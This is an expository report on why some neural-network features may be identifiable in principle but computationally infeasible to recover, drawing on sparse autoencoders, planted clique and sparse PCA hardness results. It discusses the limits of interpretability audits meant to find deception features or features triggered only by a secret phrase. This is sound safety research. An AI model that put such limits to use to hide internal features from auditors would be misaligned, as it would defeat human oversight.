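# Features that are identifiable in principle but infeasible to recover: computational limits on dictionary learning and interpretability audits

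## What it means for a feature to be identifiable but infeasible to recover

Mechanistic interpretability studies what information each layer of a neural network holds and how later layers use it. Some researchers hope to base safety audits on this work. An auditor would break a model's internal state into features, each standing for one concept, such as "this text is in French" or "this statement is false", and check each feature for anything alarming.

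Such an audit can't account for features missing from its list. If a feature is missing because the search method was poor, a better method will find it. But theoretical computer scientists and statisticians have studied many problems in which random data contain a hidden signal that exhaustive search would find but no known fast algorithm can. If some neural network features are like this, an auditor could have all the data needed to identify a feature and still have no practical way to find it.

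*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why a complete list of a model's features would be useful. Researchers would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive, and a complete list would let them make claims about all of its features at once. It would also help with dangers that nobody thought to look for. The paper adds that a model that represents the world will have to represent deception too, so the useful claim is probably that no deception feature takes part in certain computations, not that no such feature exists. A list with missing features can't support either claim. Any current list might be incomplete, because no interpretability method yet gives a certified, complete account of what a model computes (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026).

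### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector h, called the activation. Its dimension d is typically in the thousands for language models. Most work on features assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in this d-dimensional space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image network. Adding the activation for a picture of an elephant to the activation for a picture of a pink ball gave a vector close to the activation for a picture showing both.

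The assumption does not always hold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation. The survey cites evidence that adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in a targeted way, which supports the assumption, but it also lists concepts that no single direction captures.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network may use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then interfere with one another, because a feature that is present looks like a faint trace of many others that are absent. This interference is low if only a few features are present at a time.

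Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Despite the idea's popularity, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because its usual symptom, single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, can arise without it.

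The whole picture fits into one equation:

h = Dx + noise

The dictionary D is a matrix with d rows and m columns, one for each feature, and m may be much larger than d. The vector x lists the strength of every feature on this input and is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. The noise term is the part of h that the features don't explain. An auditor who runs the network on many inputs can observe the activation h for each one, but not D or x. Dictionary learning is the task of recovering D from these activations.

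A dictionary can be identifiable even when it has more features than dimensions, as an example invented for this report shows. Suppose d = 2 and there are three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart: a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). If b alone is present with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). If exactly one feature is present on each input, a plot of a few thousand activations shows three rays leaving the origin, and the directions of those rays are the dictionary.

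Now suppose that two features can be present at once and that strengths can be negative. With a and b both at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). But c alone at strength −1 gives the same point, so even someone who knows the dictionary cannot tell which features were present. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates, for the study of neural networks, a classical condition that covers both situations. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2k, no activation has two different explanations that each use at most k features. In the example, a + b + c = 0 and no two of the directions are parallel, so the spark is 3, which satisfies the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

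Three rays on a sheet of paper are easy to find. In thousands of dimensions we can't find the rays by looking at a plot, and when dozens of features are present at once, the activations don't form clean rays. Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that a sum of many sparse variables looks increasingly like Gaussian noise, by the central limit theorem. All the features are still present, but each one changes the shape of the cloud of activations only slightly.

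### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

The standard practical tool for dictionary learning on neural networks is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation h into a long vector z of proposed strengths, usually with one matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies z by a matrix W to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both halves by gradient descent, in many small steps, to reduce the average over all activations of

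‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the absolute strengths, and λ sets how heavily it penalises using many features. Penalising the number of nonzero strengths would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Some later variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. Designers usually fix the columns of W at length one, because otherwise training can lower the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging W. After training, the columns of W are the SAE's estimates of the columns of D.

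D does not appear in the formula, so a low value means that W describes the activations compactly, but not necessarily that the network was built from that description.

### Identifiable, efficient, and three different tasks

A dictionary is identifiable if the activations determine it up to harmless changes, such as reordering its columns, so that unlimited computation could find it. Interpretability papers often apply the word to a training method instead. Barez and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if its training recovers the true dictionary and strengths up to reordering and rescaling. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires only that two independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and strengths, up to order and sign, which can be tested without knowing the true ones. Both are reasonable requirements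 for a tool, but a tool can fail both on data that determine the dictionary. This report is about such cases, so here "identifiable" describes the data.

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. For d = 4,000, an algorithm that takes d³ steps needs 64 billion, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. An exhaustive search that tries just two values for each coordinate of a direction needs 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The definition is imperfect, since an algorithm that takes d²⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless in practice. Theorists accept it because it doesn't depend on the machine and usually separates practical algorithms from infeasible ones.

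A claim of infeasibility must also specify the algorithm's task. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025), a survey of hidden-signal problems, distinguishes several tasks, three of which matter to an auditor. Detection means deciding whether the data contain a hidden structure or are pure noise. Recovery means finding the structure, which for a feature means naming its direction. Certification means proving that the structure is absent. A certifying algorithm may output only "no" or "maybe". It must always output "maybe" when the structure is present, and it must output "no" on nearly all samples of pure noise.

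An algorithm for recovery normally yields one for detection, because one can run it and check whether what it returns is really there. An algorithm for certification also yields one for detection. Recovery and certification do not imply each other in general, and the three tasks can become feasible at different signal strengths. This matters for audits because auditors would like to claim that "this model has no feature of such a kind", which is a certification claim, whereas an SAE attempts recovery. Failing to recover a feature does not certify that it is absent. Detection can also be easy where recovery is hard, in which case an auditor could know that a model contains some hidden structure without being able to say what it is.

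### Four ways to miss a feature

If a network has a feature that the auditor's list omits, there are at least four possible reasons, and two hypothetical tests distinguish most of them.

| Reason for the miss | Would exhaustive search of the same data find the feature? | Would some efficient algorithm find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The data do not determine it | No | No |
| There are too few data | No | No |
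| No efficient algorithm exists | Yes | No |
| The method has the wrong objective | Yes | Yes |

This report is about only the third row. The four cases are hard to tell apart because each produces a list without the feature, and nobody has a language model's true dictionary to compare the list with.

Data do not always determine a feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that no method can separate two features that always occur together. In the example above, if a and b were always present at equal strength, every activation they produced would lie along the direction (0.5, 0.87), and a single feature pointing that way would explain the data equally well. More activations of the same kind would not help, but inputs on which one feature appears alone might. The data also fail to determine a feature that responds only to a secret phrase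 if that phrase never occurs in the inputs the auditor runs.

A feature can also be hard to recover because it is rare, which is a milder problem because more data solves it. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people who appear in fewer than one in a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Suppose a feature is present on one token in ten million, again an invented figure. A sample of a hundred million tokens then contains it about ten times, and ten noisy examples may not be enough to determine its direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, however much computation is used.

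Failures of method are the most varied, and researchers have documented many in SAEs. The penalty on feature strengths pulls them all toward zero, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces shrunken and vanished features to cases where the true features are not sparse enough. The pressure to use few features also rewards letting one feature absorb part of another. Barez and colleagues describe an SAE whose feature for "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. A third problem is that working out which few features explain an activation is itself a hard search, which the SAE's encoder replaces with one quick pass. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) calls the resulting error the amortisation gap and reports that it is worst when features are correlated or hierarchical, as real ones probably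 are.

Gradient descent can get stuck even when the objective is sound. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two features and two SAE units in which one unit responds to both features and the other never responds. A better solution exists, but no small step leads toward it. Restarting from a different point or using another algorithm may succeed, so this is not computational hardness, though it can look much like it during training. The same caution applies to the best-known complaint about SAEs. Barez and colleagues report that two runs differing only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, which could be a sign of any of the cases in the table.

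The remaining features are those that ample data determine but every efficient algorithm misses. Theorists study this case through planted problems, where they insert a known structure into random data and ask which algorithms can find it. The standard example is a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Often there is a range of signal strengths or sample sizes, called a statistical-computational gap, in which exhaustive search succeeds but no known efficient algorithm does. No method works below this range, and efficient algorithms work above it. The problems of too little data and no efficient algorithm can therefore occupy adjacent ranges of the same scale, and an auditor who can generate more activations may be able to collect enough for an efficient algorithm to work.

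### What would count as a yes

Showing that neural network features can be identifiable but infeasible to recover would require three things, all for the same set-up.

A claim that features are infeasible to recover needs a realistic model of activations, because hardness depends on how the data arise. A theorem showing that recovery is easy or hard for independent features with random directions may not hold for features that form hierarchies and tend to occur together. The model must also specify what information the searcher has. An auditor of a real network has its weights as well as its activations, so a problem that is hard from activations alone may not be hard for the auditor.

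Another is a proof of identifiability, since without one the search may be failing because there is nothing definite to find. Peng and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, assuming that every activation is an exact combination of at most K features, that the dictionary keeps different sparse combinations well apart, and that the inputs activate every set of K features with enough variety. Then any other dictionary that reproduces all the activations exactly and meets the same separation condition must use more than K features on some input, or at least 2K if it has fewer columns than the true dictionary. The proof rightly does not depend on how long it would take to find the dictionary. Its assumptions are demanding, however. Barez and colleagues warn that classical results of this type need feature directions close to perpendicular, and that considerable overlap is probably unavoidable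 in large language models.

Showing that recovery is infeasible requires evidence against all efficient algorithms, not just a list of the ones that have failed. NP-hardness does not provide that evidence, because it concerns the worst case and an auditor faces typical ones. Finding the best sparse explanation of an activation is NP-hard even when the dictionary is known, as Nelson and colleagues note. This means that no efficient algorithm handles every possible case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists do not believe. But finding the largest fully connected group in a network is also NP-hard, and fast methods can still find a planted group if it is large enough.

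Theorists cannot currently prove outright that a problem has no efficient algorithm for typical cases, because such a proof would settle the P versus NP question. They rely instead on two kinds of partial evidence. They show that an efficient algorithm for the new problem would also solve an older one that has resisted decades of attempts, or they prove that a broad family of algorithms, including most of the known good ones, fails. In a survey that largely defends the second approach, Wein cautions readers against overconfidence in the conjectures based on it.

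## The planted clique: a hidden signal with no known fast search

The planted clique problem is the standard example of a statistical-computational gap. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges between some pairs of them, and a clique is a group of vertices in which every pair has an edge. An instance of the problem starts with n vertices and a fair coin toss for each pair, with heads adding an edge. Then k vertices are chosen at random, and any missing edges among them are added. The searcher receives the finished graph and knows k, but not which vertices were chosen. Detection means telling such a graph from one made by coin tosses alone, and recovery means identifying the k vertices.

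About half of the clique's edges would have been there anyway, so no single edge reveals the clique. The evidence comes from many edges considered together, and it is hard to find the right ones to combine. The example below uses a graph of n = 1,000,000 vertices, with figures calculated from the formulas rather than measured in an experiment.

### Exhaustive search works from about 40 vertices

Random graphs contain small cliques by accident. If a fair coin toss decides each edge, a given set of k vertices forms a clique with probability 2 to the power −k(k − 1)/2, because it has k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Multiplying this by the number of sets of size k gives the expected number of accidental cliques, which falls towards zero once k passes about 2 log₂(n) in a graph with n vertices. Havlicek, Docter and Khot (2026) use this argument in *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements*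 to show that a planted clique can be detected from just above that size.

For a million vertices, the threshold 2 log₂(n) is about 40. There are roughly 10¹⁹² sets of 40 vertices, and each forms a clique by chance with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁰, so the expected number of accidental cliques of that size is about 2 × 10⁻⁴³. A clique of 40 vertices was therefore almost certainly planted. The formula drops smaller terms, and the exact expected counts put the largest accidental clique at about 33 vertices. A planted clique well below the threshold is no larger than the accidental ones, and Wein notes that no procedure can detect it, however long it runs.

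A clique of 40 is identifiable, but a naive search for it has to go through 10¹⁹² sets of 40 vertices. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ sets per second would need 10¹⁷⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

The search never needs to try sets much larger than 40, even if the planted clique has 500 members. Once it finds 40 of them, it can collect every vertex joined to all 40. A vertex outside the clique meets that condition with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, so the collected vertices are almost certainly the rest of the clique. The running time is therefore quasi-polynomial, n^O(log n). The search is not efficient, because the exponent grows with n, but the exponent grows slowly enough to keep the total far below the 2ⁿ steps needed to try every subset of the vertices.

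### Fast methods need about 1,000

The simplest fast test counts edges. A random graph has about n²/4 edges, with a standard deviation of about n/2.8. Planting a clique of k vertices joins the roughly half of its k²/2 pairs that were not already connected, which adds about k²/4 edges. This increase is comparable to the random variation when k² is comparable to n, so the test needs k to be at least around √n.

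In a graph with a million vertices, the standard deviation of the edge count is about 354,000. Planting a clique of 1,000 vertices adds 250,000 edges, or 0.71 standard deviations, so someone who guesses from the edge count alone whether a clique was planted will be right about 64% of the time. That accuracy is 92% for a clique of 2,000 and 50.1% for a clique of 100, which adds fewer than 2,500 edges.

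Recovering the clique is harder. Each vertex has about 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of about 500, and belonging to a clique of 1,000 adds about 500 more. But about 160,000 ordinary vertices exceed the average by at least that much by chance. Picking the vertices with the most neighbours works only when the clique size k is a sufficiently large multiple of √(n log n), which is several thousand vertices here.

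Better methods use the whole graph at once. One method represents the graph as a table of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each pair of vertices and +1 for an edge. The clique is a block of +1s in this table. Once k exceeds √n, the block produces an unusually large eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole table lines up with one pattern. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reviews this method and half a dozen others, including convex optimisation, gradient descent and pruning. The best of the very fast ones is a message-passing algorithm by Deshpande and Montanari, which repeatedly updates an estimate of whether each vertex belongs to the clique. It recovers cliques of 0.61√n vertices in roughly n² steps, hardly more than it takes to read the graph's n²/2 or so entries.

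These methods use quite different ideas, but they all fail when the clique is smaller than some multiple of √n. A searcher can lower that multiple by guessing some of the clique's members. Suppose a graph of a million vertices hides a clique of 500, and the searcher correctly guesses two of its members. Only about 250,000 vertices are joined to both, and these include the rest of the clique. The searcher now has to find about 500 vertices among 250,000, and √250,000 is 500, so the fast methods work again. A random pair lies inside the clique about once in four million draws, so a few million attempts are enough. Each extra guessed vertex multiplies the work by about √n and shrinks the smallest findable clique by a factor of √2.

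A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore find a planted clique whose size is any fixed fraction of √n. For a clique of n^0.4 vertices, that fraction shrinks as n grows, so the number of guesses has to grow like log n and the running time becomes quasi-polynomial again.

### Four kinds of evidence that the gap is real

The planted clique conjecture, in the version that Havlicek and colleagues use, holds that for every fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect a planted clique of n^(1/2 − ε) vertices with an advantage over guessing that stays above zero as n grows. Nobody can currently prove it. Theorists have four main reasons to believe it, but each has a weakness.

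A reduction converts instances of one problem into instances of another, so that a fast algorithm for the second would also solve the first. Planted clique is usually the starting problem. Kunisky and Mao list problems whose hardness follows from that of planted clique, among them detecting a block of raised values in a noisy matrix, finding communities in networks, and sparse PCA, the search for one hidden direction in high-dimensional data. Reductions also connect versions of the planted clique conjecture to one another. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Hirahara and Shimizu that many common formulations are equivalent.

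This makes the conjecture useful and gives people working on many different problems a chance to refute it, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. If someone found a fast algorithm for planted clique, all the hardness results derived from the conjecture would lose their support, although the problems themselves might still be hard.

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm works only from noisy averages over the data. Many practical methods, including gradient descent, can be rewritten this way, and researchers have proved that SQ algorithms fail at clique sizes well below √n. Planted clique supplies only one graph, with no sample to average over, so the theorem concerns a related version in which each data point is one vertex's list of connections. The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms that exploit exact relations between individual data points. The usual example is Gaussian elimination, the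 standard way to solve linear equations, which quickly solves systems of parity equations that no SQ algorithm can solve quickly.

*Sum-of-squares bounds.* Sum-of-squares is a hierarchy of convex optimisation problems. Level d replaces the question "could this graph contain a clique of size k?" with a looser question that a computer can answer in time n^O(d). Higher levels are tighter but slower. Kunisky and Mao give the best known lower bound, which shows that level d fails for cliques of up to n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)) vertices, for some constant c. The correction in the exponent shrinks to zero slowly as n grows, so the bound leaves out a narrow range of clique sizes just below √n.

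These proofs show that the relaxation cannot rule out a large clique even in a purely random graph. Strictly, they are about certification, and a method that fails to certify could in principle still find a clique that is present.

The low-degree method tests whether any low-degree polynomial in the data behaves differently when a clique is present. It is now the usual way to predict where a gap lies, because the calculation is often short and gives definite thresholds.

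All four concern classical computers. Havlicek and colleagues point out that it is still open whether comparable barriers hold for quantum algorithms that receive the same single graph. They also show that a quantum computer can detect cliques as small as just above 2 log₂(n) vertices in about n² steps if it receives a quantum state that encodes the whole distribution of graphs in superposition, instead of one graph drawn from it.

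### The low-degree likelihood ratio

Let P be the distribution of graphs with a planted clique and Q the distribution of purely random ones. The best possible test, ignoring running time, uses the likelihood ratio

L(G) = P(G) / Q(G)

which measures how much more probable the graph G is under planting. For planted clique it has a simple meaning: L(G) is the number of k-vertex cliques in G divided by the number expected in a purely random graph. The optimal test therefore counts cliques, which is exhaustive search under another name.

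The low-degree method replaces L with the best approximation to it that a fast algorithm might plausibly compute. Set X_ij to +1 if vertices i and j share an edge and −1 if they don't. Any function of the graph is then a polynomial in these variables. The edge count has degree 1 and the triangle count has degree 3. Write L≤D for the part of L with degree at most D. Its size has an exact formula,

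‖L≤D‖² = Σ (E_P[X_H])²

where the sum runs over all sets H of at most D pairs of vertices, X_H is the product of the variables in H, and E_P is the average over planted graphs. This size equals the largest value that any polynomial f of degree D can reach for the ratio of its average under P to its root-mean-square under Q. If it stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of that degree can separate the two kinds of graph with vanishing error.

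The √n threshold drops out of this formula. In a purely random graph X_H averages zero, unless H is empty, because each variable is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With a planted clique, X_H is always +1 if all the vertices it touches happen to lie in the clique, and otherwise it still averages zero. If H touches v vertices, its average is therefore about (k/n)^v. A pattern on v vertices, such as a triangle, fits into the graph in at most n^v places, so all its copies together contribute at most about

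n^v × (k/n)^(2v) = (k²/n)^v

to the sum. When k is much smaller than √n, the base k²/n is tiny and larger patterns contribute even less. When k is a large multiple of √n, larger patterns contribute more and more. As a check, the pattern consisting of a single edge contributes k⁴/(2n²). At k = √n that is 1/2, the square of the 0.71 standard deviations found earlier by counting edges.

There are many patterns, so even tiny contributions can add up, which is how exhaustive search succeeds. The polynomial that counts cliques of 40 vertices has degree 780, with one variable for each pair of vertices. In general, its degree is of order (log n)². Theorists usually use polynomials of degree around log n as a stand-in for polynomial-time algorithms, and at those degrees the sum stays bounded for every k of the form n^(1/2 − ε).

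The degree is set at log n because a proof that covers all polynomials of about that degree also covers the best known fast methods for this problem. Spectral methods amount to such polynomials, since one can read a table's largest eigenvalue from a power of the table of order log n. The message-passing algorithm of Deshpande and Montanari amounts to a signed count of trees, which is also a low-degree polynomial.

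Low-degree polynomials fail on some problems that other fast algorithms can solve. Choi and colleagues cite known examples, so they present their own low-degree bounds as conjectural evidence.

Their results also show that a hidden structure does not always create a gap between exhaustive and fast tests. They studied graphs in which every pair of vertices carries a random number with standard deviation 1, and the numbers on a hidden set of edges have their average raised by μ. Fast tests do as well as exhaustive ones, up to small factors, when the hidden edges form a star, path, perfect matching or spanning tree, but not when they form a clique. With 100 clique members among a million vertices, their formulas give a threshold of roughly μ = 0.1 for exhaustive search and μ = 1 for fast tests. The second threshold agrees with one that Ma and Wu derived in 2015 by reduction from planted clique,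 which is a quite different kind of evidence. To argue that neural network features are hard to recover, one would need to show that they resemble the clique in this respect rather than the path.

### Faster algorithms at √n, and the exponent of matrix multiplication

Kunisky and Mao used the low-degree method in reverse, to design algorithms. They asked how fast one can find a clique of λ√n vertices for each constant λ. Their algorithms count small patterns, giving each copy a sign according to which of its edges are present. Richer families of patterns reveal smaller cliques but take longer to count. Counting only trees finds cliques down to λ = 0.61, the same as message passing. Also counting patterns one step more complex than trees (those of treewidth 2) lowers this to λ = 0.332.

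Listing every copy of every pattern would take too long, so one of the new algorithms colours the vertices at random and counts only copies whose vertices all have different colours. This standard technique lets a computer build the count piece by piece. Some of that work can be written as matrix multiplication, which has fast algorithms. The other new algorithm combines tree counting with the method of guessing clique members described above, and uses matrix products to handle all the guesses together instead of one after another.

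The table gives the exponent τ in the running time n^τ of randomised algorithms. The clique sizes and the last column are calculated from Kunisky and Mao's formulas.

| λ | Clique size at n = 1,000,000 | τ, earlier work | τ, Kunisky and Mao | τ with ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6066 | 607 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.4289 | 429 | 2.50 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 0.3320 | 332 | 3.00 | 2.37 | 2.25 |
| 0.3033 | 303 | 3.00 | 2.37 | 2.25 |
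| 0.2145 | 215 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 2.75 |
| 0.1517 | 152 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.1073 | 107 | 4.50 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 0.0759 | 76 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 4.20 |

The last column reflects a result that came after their paper. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that a computer can multiply two n × n matrices in about n^ω steps. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and every method needs at least about n², because the answer has n² entries. Many theorists expected ω to be 2. Kunisky and Mao remarked that if ω = 2, their treewidth-2 algorithm would run in time nearly linear in the size of the input, or about n² steps, and would find cliques little more than half the size of the smallest that message passing can find.

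OpenAI's models first proved that ω is at most 9/4, a result listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) and worked through in Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). This bound reduces the running time of the treewidth-2 algorithm for planted clique to n^2.25, from the n^2.37 that Kunisky and Mao could claim in September. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that ω equals 9/4, which Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), so multiplication of square matrices will never make the algorithm nearly linear.

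Some other method might still run in nearly linear time. For cliques of 0.43√n vertices, the running-time exponent of 2.04 comes from multiplying long, thin matrices, and ω = 9/4 does not by itself prevent that exponent from falling to 2. So it is again unclear whether 0.61√n, where message passing stops working, is a real limit for nearly linear algorithms.

None of these algorithms reaches the cliques covered by the conjecture, which are smaller than √n by a polynomial factor. As λ shrinks, the exponent of the running time grows like log₂(1/λ), so halving the clique multiplies the running time by about n. Each row of the table describes a polynomial-time algorithm, but for a clique of n^0.4 vertices, λ would eventually fall below every value in any such table as n grew.

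The distinction is less clear for a single graph. At n = 1,000,000, n^3.72 is about 2 × 10²² steps, which is enormous but far fewer than 10¹⁹². The exponents leave out factors that could make the actual number of steps much higher. Even so, a hardness conjecture about ever larger graphs does not establish exactly when searching one graph of fixed size becomes infeasible, and an auditor also faces one network of fixed size.

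The conjecture has not been refuted so far. OpenAI's October collection of results includes 40 groups in theoretical computer science, but none of the titles concerns planted clique. One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing assumption about the hardness of approximation. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that P versus NP was also still open on 3 December and advises against expecting AI to settle it soon. A proof that P = NP would refute the planted clique conjecture, since a fast algorithm for finding cliques in every graph would also find planted ones. The conjecture would remain open if P ≠ NP were proved, because the graphs that make the problem hard might all be atypical.

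In October, OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of simple logical conditions on n variables, needs time exponential in n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the hypothesis had implied that no algorithm finds k-vertex cliques in arbitrary graphs much faster than by trying all the subsets, a conclusion that no longer follows. But the planted clique conjecture did not depend on the hypothesis, and the new 3-SAT algorithm, though faster than exponential, is far slower than the n^O(log n) search that already finds planted cliques.

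## One hidden direction in high-dimensional data

Planted clique is only an indirect guide to how hard a feature is to find, because an auditor studying a layer of a network has a list of activations rather than a graph. In a closer analogue, the data are random vectors that look like pure noise except along one hidden direction v. In sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the vectors vary more along v than along other directions. In non-Gaussian component analysis, they vary equally in every direction, and only the shape of the distribution along v is unusual. Both problems have a statistical-computational gap. For a layer with a few thousand dimensions, a billion activations are enough for efficient algorithms to find v in sparse PCA unless the signal is very faint. In non-Gaussian component analysis, the same number can be enough to identify v in principle but far too few for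 any known efficient algorithm to find it.

### Sparse PCA: extra variance along the hidden direction

Each data point is a vector of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance I + θvvᵀ, where v is a unit vector with only k nonzero entries. The variance is 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The vector v is like a feature that involves only k of a layer's d neurons. Dictionary learning assumes a different kind of sparsity, in which few features are present on each input.

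Ordinary PCA looks for the direction in which the sample varies most and makes no use of sparsity. It starts to work when the number of data points, n, passes about d/θ². If v is known to have k nonzero entries, another method is to check every set of k coordinates and measure the largest variance within each. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, prove that this search detects the hidden direction from about k log d/θ² data points, and that no test can do substantially better. But with d = 4,096 and k = 40, there are about 10⁹⁶ sets. Their fast alternative, a convex optimisation problem, needs about k²/θ² data points, up to a logarithmic factor. In Wein's phase diagram for this problem, the best known efficient methods need roughly the smaller of k²/θ² and d/θ².

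Berthet and Rigollet's evidence that fast tests can't do much better is a reduction from planted clique. The reduction starts with a graph of N vertices that may contain a clique of κ vertices. It uses n of the vertices as data points and a separate group as coordinates. An entry is +1 if the data point's vertex and the coordinate's vertex share an edge, and −1 if they don't. The reduction then adds random coordinates until there are d, shuffles everything, and multiplies each data point by a random sign.

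The entries of the resulting table are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, unless there is a clique, in which case each data point in the clique has the same sign on all of the clique's coordinates. Let v be the unit vector with equal weight on k of those coordinates. The squared projection onto v is k for a clique member and averages 1 for any other data point. A fraction κ/N of the data points are members, so the clique raises the variance along v by about θ = kκ/N.

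The planted clique conjecture covers values of κ well below √N, where θ is well below k/√N. Since N can be a fixed multiple of n, a fast test that needed far fewer than k²/θ² data points would detect cliques that no known fast algorithm can detect. The hidden direction in this construction resembles a rare feature, absent from most data points and strong on a few, but its rarity doesn't make it easy to find with so little data.

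The theorem assumes fewer data points than dimensions and k below about √d, which limits how it applies to networks. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) also notes that the reduction produces entries of ±1, so it shows hardness for a broader family of distributions and not for the Gaussian model itself. Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2014) found the same barrier for estimating v as well as detecting it, in *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) lists statistical query bounds, sum-of-squares bounds and reductions that support a gap in the Gaussian case.

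The k² barrier also describes the worst case, a sparse direction whose nonzero entries all have similar sizes. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Energy Profile Dependent Sample Complexity* (2025) argues that real signals are rarely this uniform, and that a direction with a few dominant entries should take fewer data points to recover.

For d = 4,096, k = 40 and θ = 1, exhaustive search needs about 330 data points, the fast sparse method about 1,600 and ordinary PCA about 4,100, leaving out constant factors. Berthet and Rigollet's theorems include explicit, generous constants. For an error rate of 5%, they guarantee success from about 127,000 data points for exhaustive search and 18 million for the fast method. Even the larger figure is small by the standards of interpretability research. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained SAEs on one billion activations from a language model with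 d = 4,096. Neighbouring tokens in a text give related activations, so these carry less information than a billion independent draws, but there are more than 50 times as many of them as the fast method's guarantee requires.

More data moves the gap to weaker signals. With a billion data points, exhaustive search could detect θ down to about 0.0006, and the fast sparse method down to about 0.0013. A feature in this gap would raise the variance along its direction by about 0.1%.

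The bigger difficulty in applying sparse PCA to networks is that it assumes equal variance in every direction except v. A real layer has thousands of features that each add variance, so the direction of largest variance need not correspond to any single feature. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) relaxes this assumption considerably, but v must still have the largest variance, by a margin of about 10% in its basic version.

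Researchers can keep high-variance directions from dominating by whitening the activations, which means applying a linear transformation that makes the variance 1 in every direction. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) does this for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, using 500 million activations to estimate the transformation. After whitening, a search method can't use variance to find features and has to use the shape of the distribution instead.

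### Non-Gaussian component analysis: an unusual shape

In non-Gaussian component analysis, the data follow some distribution A along a hidden direction v and a standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. The detection task is to distinguish such data from data that are standard Gaussian in every direction. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) calls non-Gaussian component analysis a standard benchmark for establishing computational hardness, and theorists have used it to show that many other learning problems are hard.

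The difficulty depends on the moments of A. The moment of order t is the average of the t-th power, and for a standard Gaussian the moments of orders 1 to 6 are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15. Let s be the lowest order at which A's moment differs from the Gaussian's. A variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has moments 0, 1, 0 and 1, so s = 4. A variable that is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise √3 or −√3 with equal probability has moments 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 9, so s = 6. A histogram of either variable clearly differs from a bell curve, but a searcher can plot it only after finding v.

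Exhaustive search tries a fine grid of directions, projects the data onto each and checks whether the result looks Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues state in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) that about d data points are enough under mild conditions, whatever the value of s. But the number of directions to try is exponential in d.

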